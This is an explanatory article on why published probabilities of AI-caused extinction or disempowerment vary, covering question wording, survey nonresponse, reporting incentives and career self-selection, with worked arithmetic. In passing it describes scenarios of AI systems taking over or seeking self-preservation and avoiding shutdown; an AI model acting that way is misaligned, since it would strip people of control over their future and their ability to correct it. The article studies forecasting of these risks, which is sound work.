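# Selection effects and incentives in published estimates of AI existential risk

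## How an estimate of AI existential risk comes to be published

Estimates of AI existential risk are the probabilities people give for artificial intelligence wiping out humanity or permanently taking away its control over its future. Researchers, company leaders, forecasters and commentators produce them, and newspapers have often printed them since 2023. The estimates vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues, in which the median answer was 5%. The median was 25% among 59 leaders in AI safety and related fields who answered a survey before a February 2026 summit. Estimates by named individuals range from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's 0% to the 99.99% that Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) attributes to the AI safety scientist Roman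 Yampolskiy.

Published estimates differ partly because forecasters disagree about the future. But forecasters were also often answering different questions, and the ways their estimates came to be published favour some people and some answers over others.

### What the numbers measure

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. This would include a world in which everyone survives but AI systems permanently make all the important decisions. P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is the informal name for a person's stated probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe.

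An estimate of AI existential risk, or p(doom), is a subjective probability, a measure of someone's own uncertainty. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts it with the work of John Graunt, who found from London parish death records in 1662 that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could check Graunt's figure, but there are no records of past human extinctions from which to calculate a p(doom). AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* compares a p(doom) of 20% to a sports fan giving a team a 20% chance of winning. The fan might bet on the match at 4 to 1, even if the two teams had never met. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10–20%, told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios reported.

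Even a guess depends heavily on how the question is worded, as a set of guesses that Paul Christiano published in April 2023 shows. Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the company's board in September 2026, put the probability of AI systems taking over at 22%. The probability of most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete was 20%, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. The probability of humanity irreversibly ruining its future in those ten years was 46%, made up of 22 points for takeover, 9 for mass death without takeover, and 15 for everything else, such as a permanent dystopia. Christiano could therefore truthfully have reported a p(doom) of 11% or 46%, depending on the definition.

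Estimates also depend on the conditions attached to them. Christiano put the chance of takeover by AI systems that people themselves build at 15%, but at more like 50% if nobody tried to avoid it. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, gives 50% if someone creates superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Someone who agreed with Irving, but saw only a 40% chance of superintelligence and no danger without it, would give 20% overall. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of 70% for the risk from "unimpeded AI development" among 89 people who attended a talk at Harvard. This assumes that nobody steps in, so it may be well above the same people's estimate of the actual risk.

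Estimates also cover different time spans. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the odds of human extinction within the next decade were over 10%. The February 2026 survey asked about the period up to 2100. Isaac King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), which lists many such variants, notes that the podcast host Lex Fridman apparently uses "p(doom)" to mean the probability that AI kills everyone at any point in the future. Someone who expects superhuman AI in the 2060s could sincerely answer close to zero for the next decade and 30% for any point in the future.

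Loose wording can also hide agreement. In a comment on King's essay, a reader imagines two people who both think humanity will very likely lose control and both doubt that AI will kill everyone. One counts loss of control as doom and says 90%, the other counts only extinction and says 5%, and they conclude that they disagree about AI.

Some of the spread would remain even if the questions were better. Both surveys asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment in nearly the same words. The AI researchers' version set no deadline, which if anything should have raised their answers, but their median was 5%. The safety leaders, who were asked only about the years to 2100, gave a median of 25%. AI improved a great deal between the two surveys, which may explain some of the gap but probably not most of it, because in 2021, before that progress, 44 people working on long-term AI risk gave a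 median of 30% to a differently worded question. The other obvious difference between the two surveys is that one polled AI researchers and the other polled safety leaders.

### From an in-joke to a headline

The earliest known use of "p(doom)" appears to be a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community, whose members habitually put probabilities on their beliefs. Tyler was commenting on a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wondered whether our version of Earth's history is one of the failures. Cosmos Institute describes the term as an inside joke in its early years, and for more than a decade it remained shorthand among rationalists and some AI researchers.

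In 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, began to warn the public about the technology. Reporters started using the term p(doom). By July a business magazine was telling readers how to calculate their own score, and in December *The New York Times* described p(doom) as a grim new metric in Silicon Valley.

King, who wants AI risk taken seriously, argued in a January 2024 essay that p(doom) had become a tribal marker, that some people quoted a high figure to show that they belonged, and that opponents found the term easy to mock. The sceptical essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes much the same observation. Neither essay measures how common this is, and King labels the January 2024 one as speculation informed by arguments on Twitter. Still, they give a reason to suspect that a stated p(doom)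 sometimes reflects the speaker's social group as well as their beliefs about AI.

### The steps from belief to print

A belief about AI risk must pass through several stages before a newspaper reports it, and it can be dropped or changed at any of them.

Selection begins with who takes up the subject. People who expect AI to transform the world have a reason to become AI researchers, and those who think it may end the world have a reason to join the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, funders and writers whose main aim is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. People who find both ideas silly will mostly do something else, so their low estimates are missing from every later count of experts. Selection can also remove high estimates from companies that build AI, because employees who come to think the product may kill everybody have a reason to leave, and others with the same worry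 may never apply.

Once people enter a field, they hear some arguments constantly and others hardly at all, which changes their beliefs. This effect is hard to separate from selection, which changes only the mix of people in the field. The Harvard audience, for example, had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and gave the median estimate of 70% after listening to a talk and a discussion about it. The researchers had also surveyed the same people beforehand, which helps isolate the effect of the event but doesn't capture the views of people who chose not to attend.

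Most people who hold a view never publish it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, did so while resigning in September 2026, in a post that accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger gave the figure of over 10% in a post backing Coxon. Plenty of employees with similar worries presumably keep quiet out of concern for their jobs and colleagues. Sceptics stay silent for other reasons. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in 2023 that a large fraction of the AI community did not want to talk about the subject, and that many scoffed at the idea of discussing p(doom). If those who scoffed would give very low estimates when pressed, their silence raises the average of the published estimates.

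Somebody also has to ask for the estimate. Survey organisers choose whom to contact, summit hosts choose whom to invite, and reporters tend to call people they have heard of. A researcher with no public profile and an unremarkable estimate, such as 3%, may well appear only as one anonymous answer in a large survey.

The estimate a person gives is less firm than it looks in print. AISafety.info records an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, claimed to be an optimist when asked for a p(doom). The interviewer asked whether that meant 0%, and Khan replied that it was more like 15%. Without the follow-up question, the interview would have produced no number. Hinton's independent impression, meaning what he would believe from the arguments alone, is above 50%. The familiar 10–20% is his all-things-considered view, which gives weight to other people's opinions.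 Christiano admitted to saying 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without any new evidence. A range avoids that false precision, but a commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an online post about one long analysis of the risk, warned that readers of a range come away anchored to its lowest number.

Lists and news stories then shorten the estimate. Compilers keep the name and the percentage but tend to move the event, the date and the condition into a note, so Hubinger's ten-year figure appears beside figures for 2100 and figures with no date. Christiano had published the detailed breakdown because people were misreading numbers from a podcast. Six days later, a newspaper headline still gave his estimate as a 50% chance that AI ends in "doom", and called him the "ChatGPT creator".

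Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists Hubinger's figure alongside Hinton's 10–20% for extinction and a 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for things going "really, really badly", which may not be the same event. The article also says readers took Hubinger's post as a blunder or as fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, although prominent people had been giving similar odds for years. Fortune (2026) makes a related point about Coxon, noting that more senior people had issued versions of the same warning at least four times since 2023. The main change was the reach, with over 100 million views. Someone who first encountered the idea that week could easily have concluded that AI researchers had just changed their minds.

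### Selection, incentives and sincere error

Three different things can go wrong along this route, and critics of the estimates often run them together.

A selection effect is a gap between the estimates the public sees and the estimates people hold, caused by how some estimates become public and others don't. It can occur even when everyone is honest. It is usually called self-selection when people sort themselves, by choosing whether to enter a field, attend an event or answer a survey. An incentive leads people to give a higher or lower number in public than in private because doing so brings money, attention or the approval of colleagues. Sincere error can occur without either, when a person reports exactly what they believe but is mistaken, perhaps because a flawed argument persuaded them.

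*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* lists reasons why estimates may be too high, including selection, incentives and sincere error. It claims that belief in AI's power draws people into AI research, which is a selection effect. It also claims that a high p(doom) signals commitment to a cause, and that some scoring rules punish a forecaster far more for calling a real danger impossible than for overstating a remote one. Both of these are incentives. The essay also suggests that forecasters mostly keep the opinions they arrived with because so little evidence could change them, which would be sincere error if those opinions were wrong. These mechanisms are plausible, but the essay does not estimate how many percentage points any of them adds.

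Selection, incentives and error call for different remedies. Researchers can address selection by seeking out people who have not given estimates. They can reduce the effect of incentives by letting people answer anonymously, or by having someone who cannot reward or punish the answer ask in private. Neither remedy corrects error, since a complete, anonymous survey of a mistaken profession would precisely measure its mistaken view. The categories can also overlap, because a person who repeats a number to fit in may come to believe it.

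Finding one of these biases in an estimate does not refute it. If engineers who think a dam is unsafe are more likely to join a campaign to drain it, a poll of the campaigners will overstate how worried engineers are in general, and it would not show whether the concrete is cracking. The bias does affect how much the poll should change anyone's mind. If the AI safety community would report a median of about 25% whether the true risk was large or small, because only worried people join, then that figure is weak evidence in either direction. It is then sensible to rely on the arguments and any other evidence, which may support a high estimate or a low one.

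People who study a danger for years may be more worried because they know more about it, or they may have studied it because they were already worried. The first explanation is a problem for anyone who wants to discount their estimates, and a single survey cannot distinguish it from the second. A near-zero estimate needs the same kind of discount if it comes from someone who has never looked into the arguments or who has an AI product to sell. The sceptical essay's central claim is that the forecasts are too unreliable for governments to act on, which is compatible with the risk being high.

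## The arithmetic of selection and incentives

Nobody has directly measured most of the biases that selection and incentives could cause, but simple arithmetic shows how large a bias would have to be to overturn a given result. Economists have spent decades studying how paid forecasters distort their forecasts when money and reputation are at stake.

### When worried people answer more often

Call a researcher worried if they give at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 38% of respondents were worried in this sense. The share among everyone invited depends on the response ratio, k, which is how many times likelier a worried person was to answer than an unworried one. If s is the worried share of respondents, the worried share of the whole population is

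p = (s/k) / (s/k + 1 − s)

Dividing the number of worried respondents by k corrects for their over-representation. If k is 3, the 38 worried people in every 100 respondents count as 12.7 and the other 62 are unchanged, so the worried share is 12.7 out of 74.7, or 17%. The table shows the formula's results for this group and for the 57.8% of respondents who gave at least 5%.

| Response ratio | Population share giving at least 10% | Population share giving at least 5% |
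|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (worried people answer less) | 48% | 67% |
| 1 (no bias) | 38% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 48% |
| 2 | 23% | 41% |
| 3 | 17% | 31% |

The survey's most quoted result, the median of 5%, is sensitive to small differences in response rates. Of those who responded, 57.8% said 5% or more. If people with that view were about 1.37 times as likely to respond as the rest, their share of everyone invited would be only half. With any higher ratio, the true median is below 5%, though perhaps not far below. About 15% of the people invited took part, so a ratio of 1.37 would mean response rates of roughly 17% and 13% in the two groups, a difference small enough to be hard to rule out.

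However, a small group of very alarmed respondents could not have produced the median. One in ten respondents gave 25% or more. Even if all of them took part only because AI risk alarms them, removing them would not change the median, because 53% of the remaining respondents gave at least 5%. The mean would fall from 9% to about 7% or lower. A slight tilt in participation across the whole profession could therefore distort the median more than heavy participation by a small, committed group, though such a group can affect the mean considerably.

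In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Paul Christiano judged a ratio of 3 implausibly large. The invitation described the topic as progress in AI, so people's views on the risk were only indirectly connected to their decision to take part. Christiano also pointed out that the largest differences between demographic groups, such as academics and people in industry, were about 1.5 to 1, and he expected any effect of opinion to be around that size, in either direction. On that view, a reported 40% could really be 30% or 50%.

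This is an educated guess, and how much it matters depends on the result. With a ratio of 1.5, more than a quarter of researchers would still give at least a 10% chance of disaster, which is a striking finding. But if the same ratio held for the group giving at least 5%, the median would fall below 5%. Some evidence suggests the bias is smaller than that. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, and concern about AI risk is unlikely to have led those people to take part.

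### Assuming nothing about the people who did not answer

The economist Charles Manski developed a stricter method that makes no assumption about the people who didn't respond. It calculates the result first as if none of them were worried, then as if all of them were. Grace and colleagues received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15%. The 38% of respondents who were worried made up about 6% of everyone invited. The true share is therefore about 6% if none of the other 85% were worried and about 91% if all of them were.

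The distance between these bounds always equals the share of people who did not answer. Inviting ten times as many researchers would not narrow it unless a larger fraction replied. Sampling error does shrink as a survey grows, but here it is already less than two percentage points either way. The median has no useful bounds, because most of the people invited did not answer and their answers could have put it anywhere.

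Even if 70% of researchers had replied, and the same share of them (57.8%) had given at least 5%, the true share among all researchers could still be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Proving that a majority gave at least 5%, without further assumptions, would have required a response rate of about 87%.

Few people would take either extreme seriously. The true share could be 6% only if every worried researcher answered and only one in ten of the others did, which is a response ratio of about 10. It could be 91% only if every unworried researcher answered and only about one in sixteen of the worried ones did. But anyone who gives a range narrower than 6% to 91% is assuming something about the response ratio, and it's better to state that assumption.

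Pollsters usually try to correct for nonresponse by weighting. If women or people in industry answer less often, each reply from those groups counts for more. This works only if opinion has no effect on who answers within each group. For example, if a field is split evenly between academia and industry, and half the academics and a fifth of the industry researchers are worried, the true share of worried researchers is 35%. If academics answer twice as often, an unweighted survey would give 40%, and weighting would bring it to 35%.

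Now suppose that worried people are also twice as likely to answer as their unworried colleagues in the same sector. The survey would find that 67% of academics and 33% of industry researchers are worried, and weighting the two sectors equally would give 50%. The weighted sample would match the field on sector, but the estimate would still be 15 points too high. Weighting by age, sex and region as well would help only to the extent that those traits explain why worried people answer more often.

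Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that industry researchers were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee. This helps correct the mix of sectors, but it can't show whether the industry researchers who answered were more worried than those who didn't. A better test would be to choose a small random sample of researchers and follow up with them until nearly all had answered. In a discussion of the survey, Christiano agreed that inviting fewer people and paying them more could be a good way to measure the bias.

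### A simple model of what people report

A second formula describes the pull of incentives. Let b be the speaker's belief and n the norm, meaning the number that colleagues or an audience regard as sensible. Suppose the speaker dislikes misreporting their belief and also dislikes departing from the norm, that both costs grow with the square of the distance, and that the second counts λ times as much as the first. The report that minimises the total cost is

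r = (b + λn) / (1 + λ)

The speaker reports b when λ is zero, and the midpoint between b and the respectable answer when λ is 1. In a community where 20% is the respectable answer, a speaker with λ of 1 who believes 4% would say 12%, and one who believes 60% would say 40%. The norm raises low estimates and lowers high ones, so opinion looks more uniform than it is. The average estimate rises only if the norm is higher than the average belief. In a company where 1% is the respectable answer, the same kind of speaker who believes 15% would say 8%.

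If journalists give more attention to higher numbers, and each extra percentage point brings the same benefit, speakers add a constant to the probability they believe. With a constant of 10 points and no norm, beliefs of 5% and 30% become reports of 15% and 40%, so the average rises and the spread stays the same. A reward for reassurance, which a company trying to calm its customers might offer, would lead speakers to subtract a constant instead.

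An incentive to keep quiet can cause nonresponse, which may distort the average published estimate even if everyone who publishes reports their beliefs honestly. Suppose five colleagues believe the risk is 2%, 5%, 8%, 35% and 50%, for an average of 20%. If the two most worried keep quiet to protect their jobs, the average of the other three is 5%. If the two least worried keep quiet because they find the subject silly, the average of the other three is 31%.

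The model is crude, particularly for very small probabilities. When λ is 1, someone who believes 0.01% in a community whose norm is 20% would report about 10%. Few people would inflate their estimate a thousandfold. If that person instead averaged the two numbers in log odds, where going from 1% to 10% is a large step, they would report about 0.5%. Which version is more accurate matters most for sceptics, whose beliefs are often in this range.

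To tell the three pressures apart, a researcher would need to ask the same people for both anonymous and named estimates. If people conform to a norm, their named estimates should cluster more tightly around it. If drama is rewarded, the named estimates should all be higher than the anonymous ones by a similar amount. If speaking publicly has drawbacks, people who give both estimates should give the same number twice, but some will answer only anonymously, and their estimates will differ from the rest. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) discusses comparing anonymous with named surveys as a test of strategic reporting among economic forecasters.

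We can't tell from published numbers alone whether people adjusted their estimates to fit in, because honest deference follows the same formula. An all-things-considered view such as Hinton's also lies between the person's independent impression and other people's opinions. People who honestly defer should give the same number in an anonymous survey, whereas people who adjusted theirs only to fit in should not.

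### What paid forecasters do

Economic forecasters are a useful group for studying these pressures because they publish numerical predictions every year and their careers depend partly on how those predictions look. Researchers have found reasons for them to stay too close to other forecasters' predictions or to move too far from them.

Scharfstein and Stein's 1990 model of herding assumes that well-informed people tend to receive similar evidence, so agreeing with others looks like a sign of competence. Someone who speaks second therefore has a reason to repeat what the first person said, even if their own evidence points the other way.

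Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, show that a forecaster can have a motive to move a forecast towards the consensus even with no other forecaster to copy. Suppose everyone expects economic growth of 2%, one forecaster has private evidence for 4%, and the two sources are equally reliable. The honest forecast is 3%. An audience that trusts the forecaster will infer from 3% that the private evidence was 4%, and will later judge the forecaster's talent by how close that 4% was to the truth. But the forecaster expects growth of 3%, and would look better informed if the audience thought the private evidence was 3%. The forecaster can give that impression by announcing 2.5%, the midpoint of 2% and 3%.

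Audiences can learn to expect such shading. In the equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen derive, forecasts no longer lean towards the consensus. But forecasters' desire to seem well informed makes their forecasts less precise, because they can credibly convey only the direction of their private evidence and not its strength.

Publicity has the opposite effect. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who all hold the same beliefs but gain attention by making the winning prediction. Suppose 100 of them agree on a 60% chance of 2% growth, a 30% chance of 3% and a 10% chance of 1%. If publicity were all that mattered, and those who were right shared it equally, then 60 would predict 2%, 30 would predict 3% and 10 would predict 1%. Nobody could do better by switching, since a likelier prediction means sharing the attention with more people.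 A newspaper reader would see disagreement even though all 100 forecasters hold the same beliefs.

An earlier working-paper version tested the model on 1,197 forecasts of the following year's US growth that 129 firms published in a newsletter between 1976 and 1995. As Laster and colleagues had predicted, independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from publicity, tended to make the outlying forecasts. Forecasters at banks and industrial companies, whose employers presumably care more about accuracy, stayed closer to the consensus. Straying from the consensus made forecasts less accurate, and among 38 firms with long records, only one beat the consensus over the whole period.

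However, the optimistic and pessimistic outliers largely cancelled out, so most types of firm had average forecasts within a tenth of a percentage point of the consensus. In the reporting model, this is more like moving away from the norm (a negative λ) than adding a constant. The study therefore supports the idea that publicity produces extreme forecasts, but it gives no reason to think that publicity pushes forecasts in the alarming direction. To show that it does so for p(doom), we would need separate evidence that audiences reward high numbers more than confident dismissals.

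Forecast errors can be used to test whether the pressure to exaggerate is stronger than the pressure to shade towards the consensus. If a forecast is honest, its error can't be predicted from the forecast itself. If forecasters exaggerate, unusually high forecasts will tend to be too high and unusually low ones too low. If they shade towards the consensus, the pattern reverses. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite two studies that found a strong pattern of exaggeration. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two motives in one model and find that forecasters report truthfully only when the motives exactly offset each other.

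Exaggeration need not be strategic, though. Forecasters who sincerely overrate their private evidence would make the same pattern of errors, and Laster and colleagues concede that their evidence for strategy is indirect. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* documents that individual forecasters revise their predictions too much, even those who do not call themselves professional forecasters. Since those people probably have less to gain from publicity, overconfidence or some other honest mistake may explain a good part of the exaggeration that looks strategic.

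### Forecasts that nobody can check

People who state a p(doom) also have careers, colleagues and audiences, so the same motives probably apply to them. The mathematics applies less well, because Ottaviani and Sørensen assume in their main model that everyone eventually observes the outcome and that forecasts cannot affect it. Growth forecasts can be checked against the figure the US government publishes every year. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to credit those who gave high estimates, and if humanity survives to 2100, someone who said 10% will not have been clearly wrong.

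In the model by Laster and colleagues, even a forecaster who cares only about publicity has to be right to receive it, which keeps the spread of forecasts no wider than the real uncertainty about growth. This restraint is weaker for p(doom) because a person can get attention for a startling figure on the day they give it. Published figures could therefore vary much more than any reasonable uncertainty about the risk would justify. Their average is also less trustworthy than the average growth forecast. Errors in growth forecasts roughly cancel because forecasters can stand out on either side of the consensus, but a p(doom) consensus of 5% leaves five percentage points of room below it and 95 above.

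Forecasters may also conform more, because an audience that will never see the outcome has to judge them in some other way, such as by whether their estimates sound reasonable. What sounds reasonable ranges from close to zero in some circles to 20% or more in others.

Warnings about AI may also change the outcome, if they lead governments or companies to take precautions. A high estimate could be sensible when given and look foolish later because people listened. Many people who give estimates want something to happen as a result, such as a new law, a pause in development or more investment. Ottaviani and Sørensen leave such partisan forecasters out of their main model because these forecasters' rewards depend on what listeners do, not on appearing talented.

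Researchers can't use forecast errors to test estimates of extinction itself. They could use them to test the same people's shorter-term predictions, such as when an AI system will pass a particular exam, and find out who habitually exaggerates how fast AI is progressing. But someone could be accurate about exams and still skew their stated p(doom), so comparing anonymous and named answers remains the more direct test of that number.

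## Who becomes an expert on AI risk

People who worry about AI are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers. Specialists in AI risk would therefore probably report more worry in a survey than equally able people who never studied the subject, even if studying it changed nobody's mind.

### How beliefs sort people into careers

Suppose 90% of young researchers put the risk at 2% and the other 10% put it at 30%, for an average of 4.8%. Suppose also that each person's chance of joining the field is proportional to their estimate, so the worried ones are 15 times as likely to join. They will then make up 62.5% of the field, and its average estimate will be 19.5%, about four times the average among the people it recruits from. If m is the average estimate in the wider population and v is the variance (the average squared distance from m), the average in the field is

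m + v/m

When everybody agrees, v is zero and self-selection has no effect. The effect grows with disagreement, so expert opinion is least representative on contested questions, where outsiders most want expert help.

Career choices also depend on whether people think they can help. Someone who is certain that AI will kill everyone no matter what anyone does has little reason to work on preventing it, so the field may lack some of the people with the highest estimates as well as some with the lowest.

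When worried people leave AI development for safety research, the average risk estimate can fall in both fields. If a graduate student who puts the risk at 15% leaves a machine-learning department where the average is 5% for a safety institute where it is 25%, both averages fall, although nobody has changed their mind. Such moves may also partly explain why generalist forecasters tend to give lower estimates than specialists, since a forecaster who becomes alarmed may take a job in AI safety and no longer count as a generalist.

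The results of an expert survey depend partly on who counts as an expert. Researchers consulted 272 specialists in AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because comparing 24 kinds of risk takes knowledge that generalist forecasters lack. The researchers acknowledge that the specialists' probabilities may be less accurate than those of proven forecasters, and that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than experts in general. Machine-learning engineers would not be a neutral group either, since they chose to build the technology, just as the specialists chose to study its dangers.

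### Surveys of people who came to a meeting

An early example is the conference on global catastrophic risks that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford held in July 2008. The institute invited people to register for an event meant to bring together experts on many dangers and raise academic interest in a neglected area. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, report that participants' median best guess for the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 5% from superintelligent AI and 19% from any cause.

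The two researchers told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out people who skipped a question, some of whom may have meant that the probability was zero. Leaving them out could have raised the median considerably. If 20 of every 100 participants left the AI question blank and all of them meant zero, the true median would be roughly the 30th lowest of the 80 written answers, not the 40th.

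The answers about AI were also unusual because the median probability was 5% both for at least a billion deaths and for extinction. For nuclear wars, the medians were 10% and 1%. Many participants apparently thought that an AI disaster large enough to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, though medians from separate questions are a loose guide to what any individual believed. That claim was distinctive of early writing on AI risk, so perhaps many participants had read some of it before they came.

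The median of 25% among safety leaders comes from a survey of attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports people trying to do as much good as they can, ran this smaller event. The results cover the 59 respondents who agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their mean estimate was 34%, the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people said 70% or more.

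The question did not mention AI, so these figures cover every cause, and the 25% is an upper bound on the respondents' median for AI alone. AI probably accounts for the largest part of most respondents' estimates, but one wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

To appear in the results, a person had to receive an invitation, answer the survey and consent to publication. The lowest of the 59 answers was 5%. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, about 42% of AI researchers gave a figure below 5%, a view missing from the summit's published answers. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since the researchers were asked only about AI. But a group of 59 would be unlikely to include nobody with such a common view unless something had kept those people out. The organisers cautioned that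 the sample probably leaned towards people who already thought the risks deserved attention.

The summit also selected for people who expected advanced AI soon. Half the respondents gave at least an even chance that AI would be able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy by 2033. A person who expects such systems in 2090 has less reason to work on AI risk now. Respondents who expected them sooner tended to give higher estimates of the risk, though the correlation between date and risk was weak (−0.25). Recruiting people with short timelines would therefore raise the average estimate somewhat, even if nobody chose them because they were worried.

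It's harder to say how well the 59 represented the AI safety community. In a discussion of the results, one critic complained that the guest list favoured a single cluster of thinkers, which accounted for perhaps 30% of thought on the subject. Another named several groups with distinct outlooks, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. The median would probably have been lower with more academics and higher with more campaigners.

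### What sceptics know about safety research

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed AI experts in general and looked for a connection between their knowledge of safety research and their level of concern. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and a tenth were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme where Field conducted the study.

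Respondents rated their familiarity with several terms from safety research, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew it less well were more likely to agree that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. The correlation was modest, at −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. Among people less familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than humans), 41% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the term.

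Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That could be true, but the small group of safety researchers may have produced most of the correlation. On a five-point scale of agreement that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Because safety researchers are a tenth of the sample and their answers differ so much from everyone else's, being one has a correlation of about −0.4 with calling the risks overstated. If being one also has a correlation of 0.5 with knowing the term, which seems plausible, the product is −0.2. This could account for nearly all of the reported correlation even if familiarity made no difference within any of the three groups. A correlation for the academics alone would be a better test.

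Knowing a community's vocabulary is also different from understanding its arguments. Most respondents did not know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% expected sufficiently advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much the same idea. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with concepts from empirical machine learning, so a sceptic could reverse Field's explanation and say that alarm comes from not knowing enough about how AI systems work.

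Field acknowledges that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to answer, and reports results separately by profession. This partly addresses the problem but has the same limitation as weighting.

### Learning the arguments or seeking them out

Studying AI risk may make people more worried about it, worried people may be more likely to study it, or both. If studying the arguments raises people's estimates of the risk, those assigned to study them should end up more worried than those assigned to read something else, and the difference should last. If the only effect is that worried people seek out the arguments, future specialists should already be more worried than their classmates before they start, and assigned reading should change little.

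Sorting can also happen while people are learning the arguments. Suppose the case for a high risk has four steps, each step convinces 80% of the people who read it, and anyone who is unconvinced stops reading. Of 1,000 people who begin, 512 read the fourth step and about 410 accept it. A survey of people who have read the whole case would find 80% agreement, even though only 41% of those who started were convinced. At each step, four-fifths of readers would also have rejected the sceptics' objections, which would make the sceptics look confused. A long argument that AI is safe would filter its readers in the same way.

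The Harvard event of March 2026 offers some evidence about learning. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes to about 180 people. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then led a 35-minute conversation that included counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both before and after. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because respondents chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved up by only one. Of the 89 respondents, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

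Newcomers moved the most. The table leaves out the one respondent who had heard nothing about the subject.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

We would expect this if people learn the arguments, find them persuasive and then have less left to learn. But newcomers' opinions may simply be easier to move, and a good talk by an optimist might have moved them just as far in the other direction. There was no comparison group that attended a different talk. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have raised their answers because they could tell what the speaker hoped for. The drop among self-described experts is based on two people. Attendees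 also rated their earlier familiarity after the event, and the talk might have changed how much they thought they had known.

Before the event, familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates. Either explanation would make better-informed people more worried, but the way an audience forms can hide that connection. In a hypothetical city of 10,000 people, half know the arguments. Of the 5,000 who know them, 3,000 are worried, compared with 2,000 of the 5,000 who don't. If 9% of the people who are worried, know the arguments or both come to a talk, and only 4% of everyone else comes, the audience will contain 270 worried and 180 unworried people who know the arguments, and 180 worried and 120 unworried people who don't. Both groups in the audience are then 60% worried, even though in the city the share is 60% among people who know the arguments and 40% among those who don't.

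Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The audience was thus at least 23 points above both groups before the event, which raised agreement by three points to 96%, although there was little room left to rise. AI advanced in the years between the polls, which may account for some of the difference between the groups, but choosing to attend a talk with such an alarming title probably accounts for much of it.

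The same talk might have had less effect on people who stayed home because they had already heard the argument and found it weak. The format may matter too. In a June 2023 debate in Canada, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI poses an existential threat, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against them. Two-thirds of the audience agreed with the proposition at the start. According to Munk Debates (2023), which staged the event, only 3% had changed their opinion by the end.

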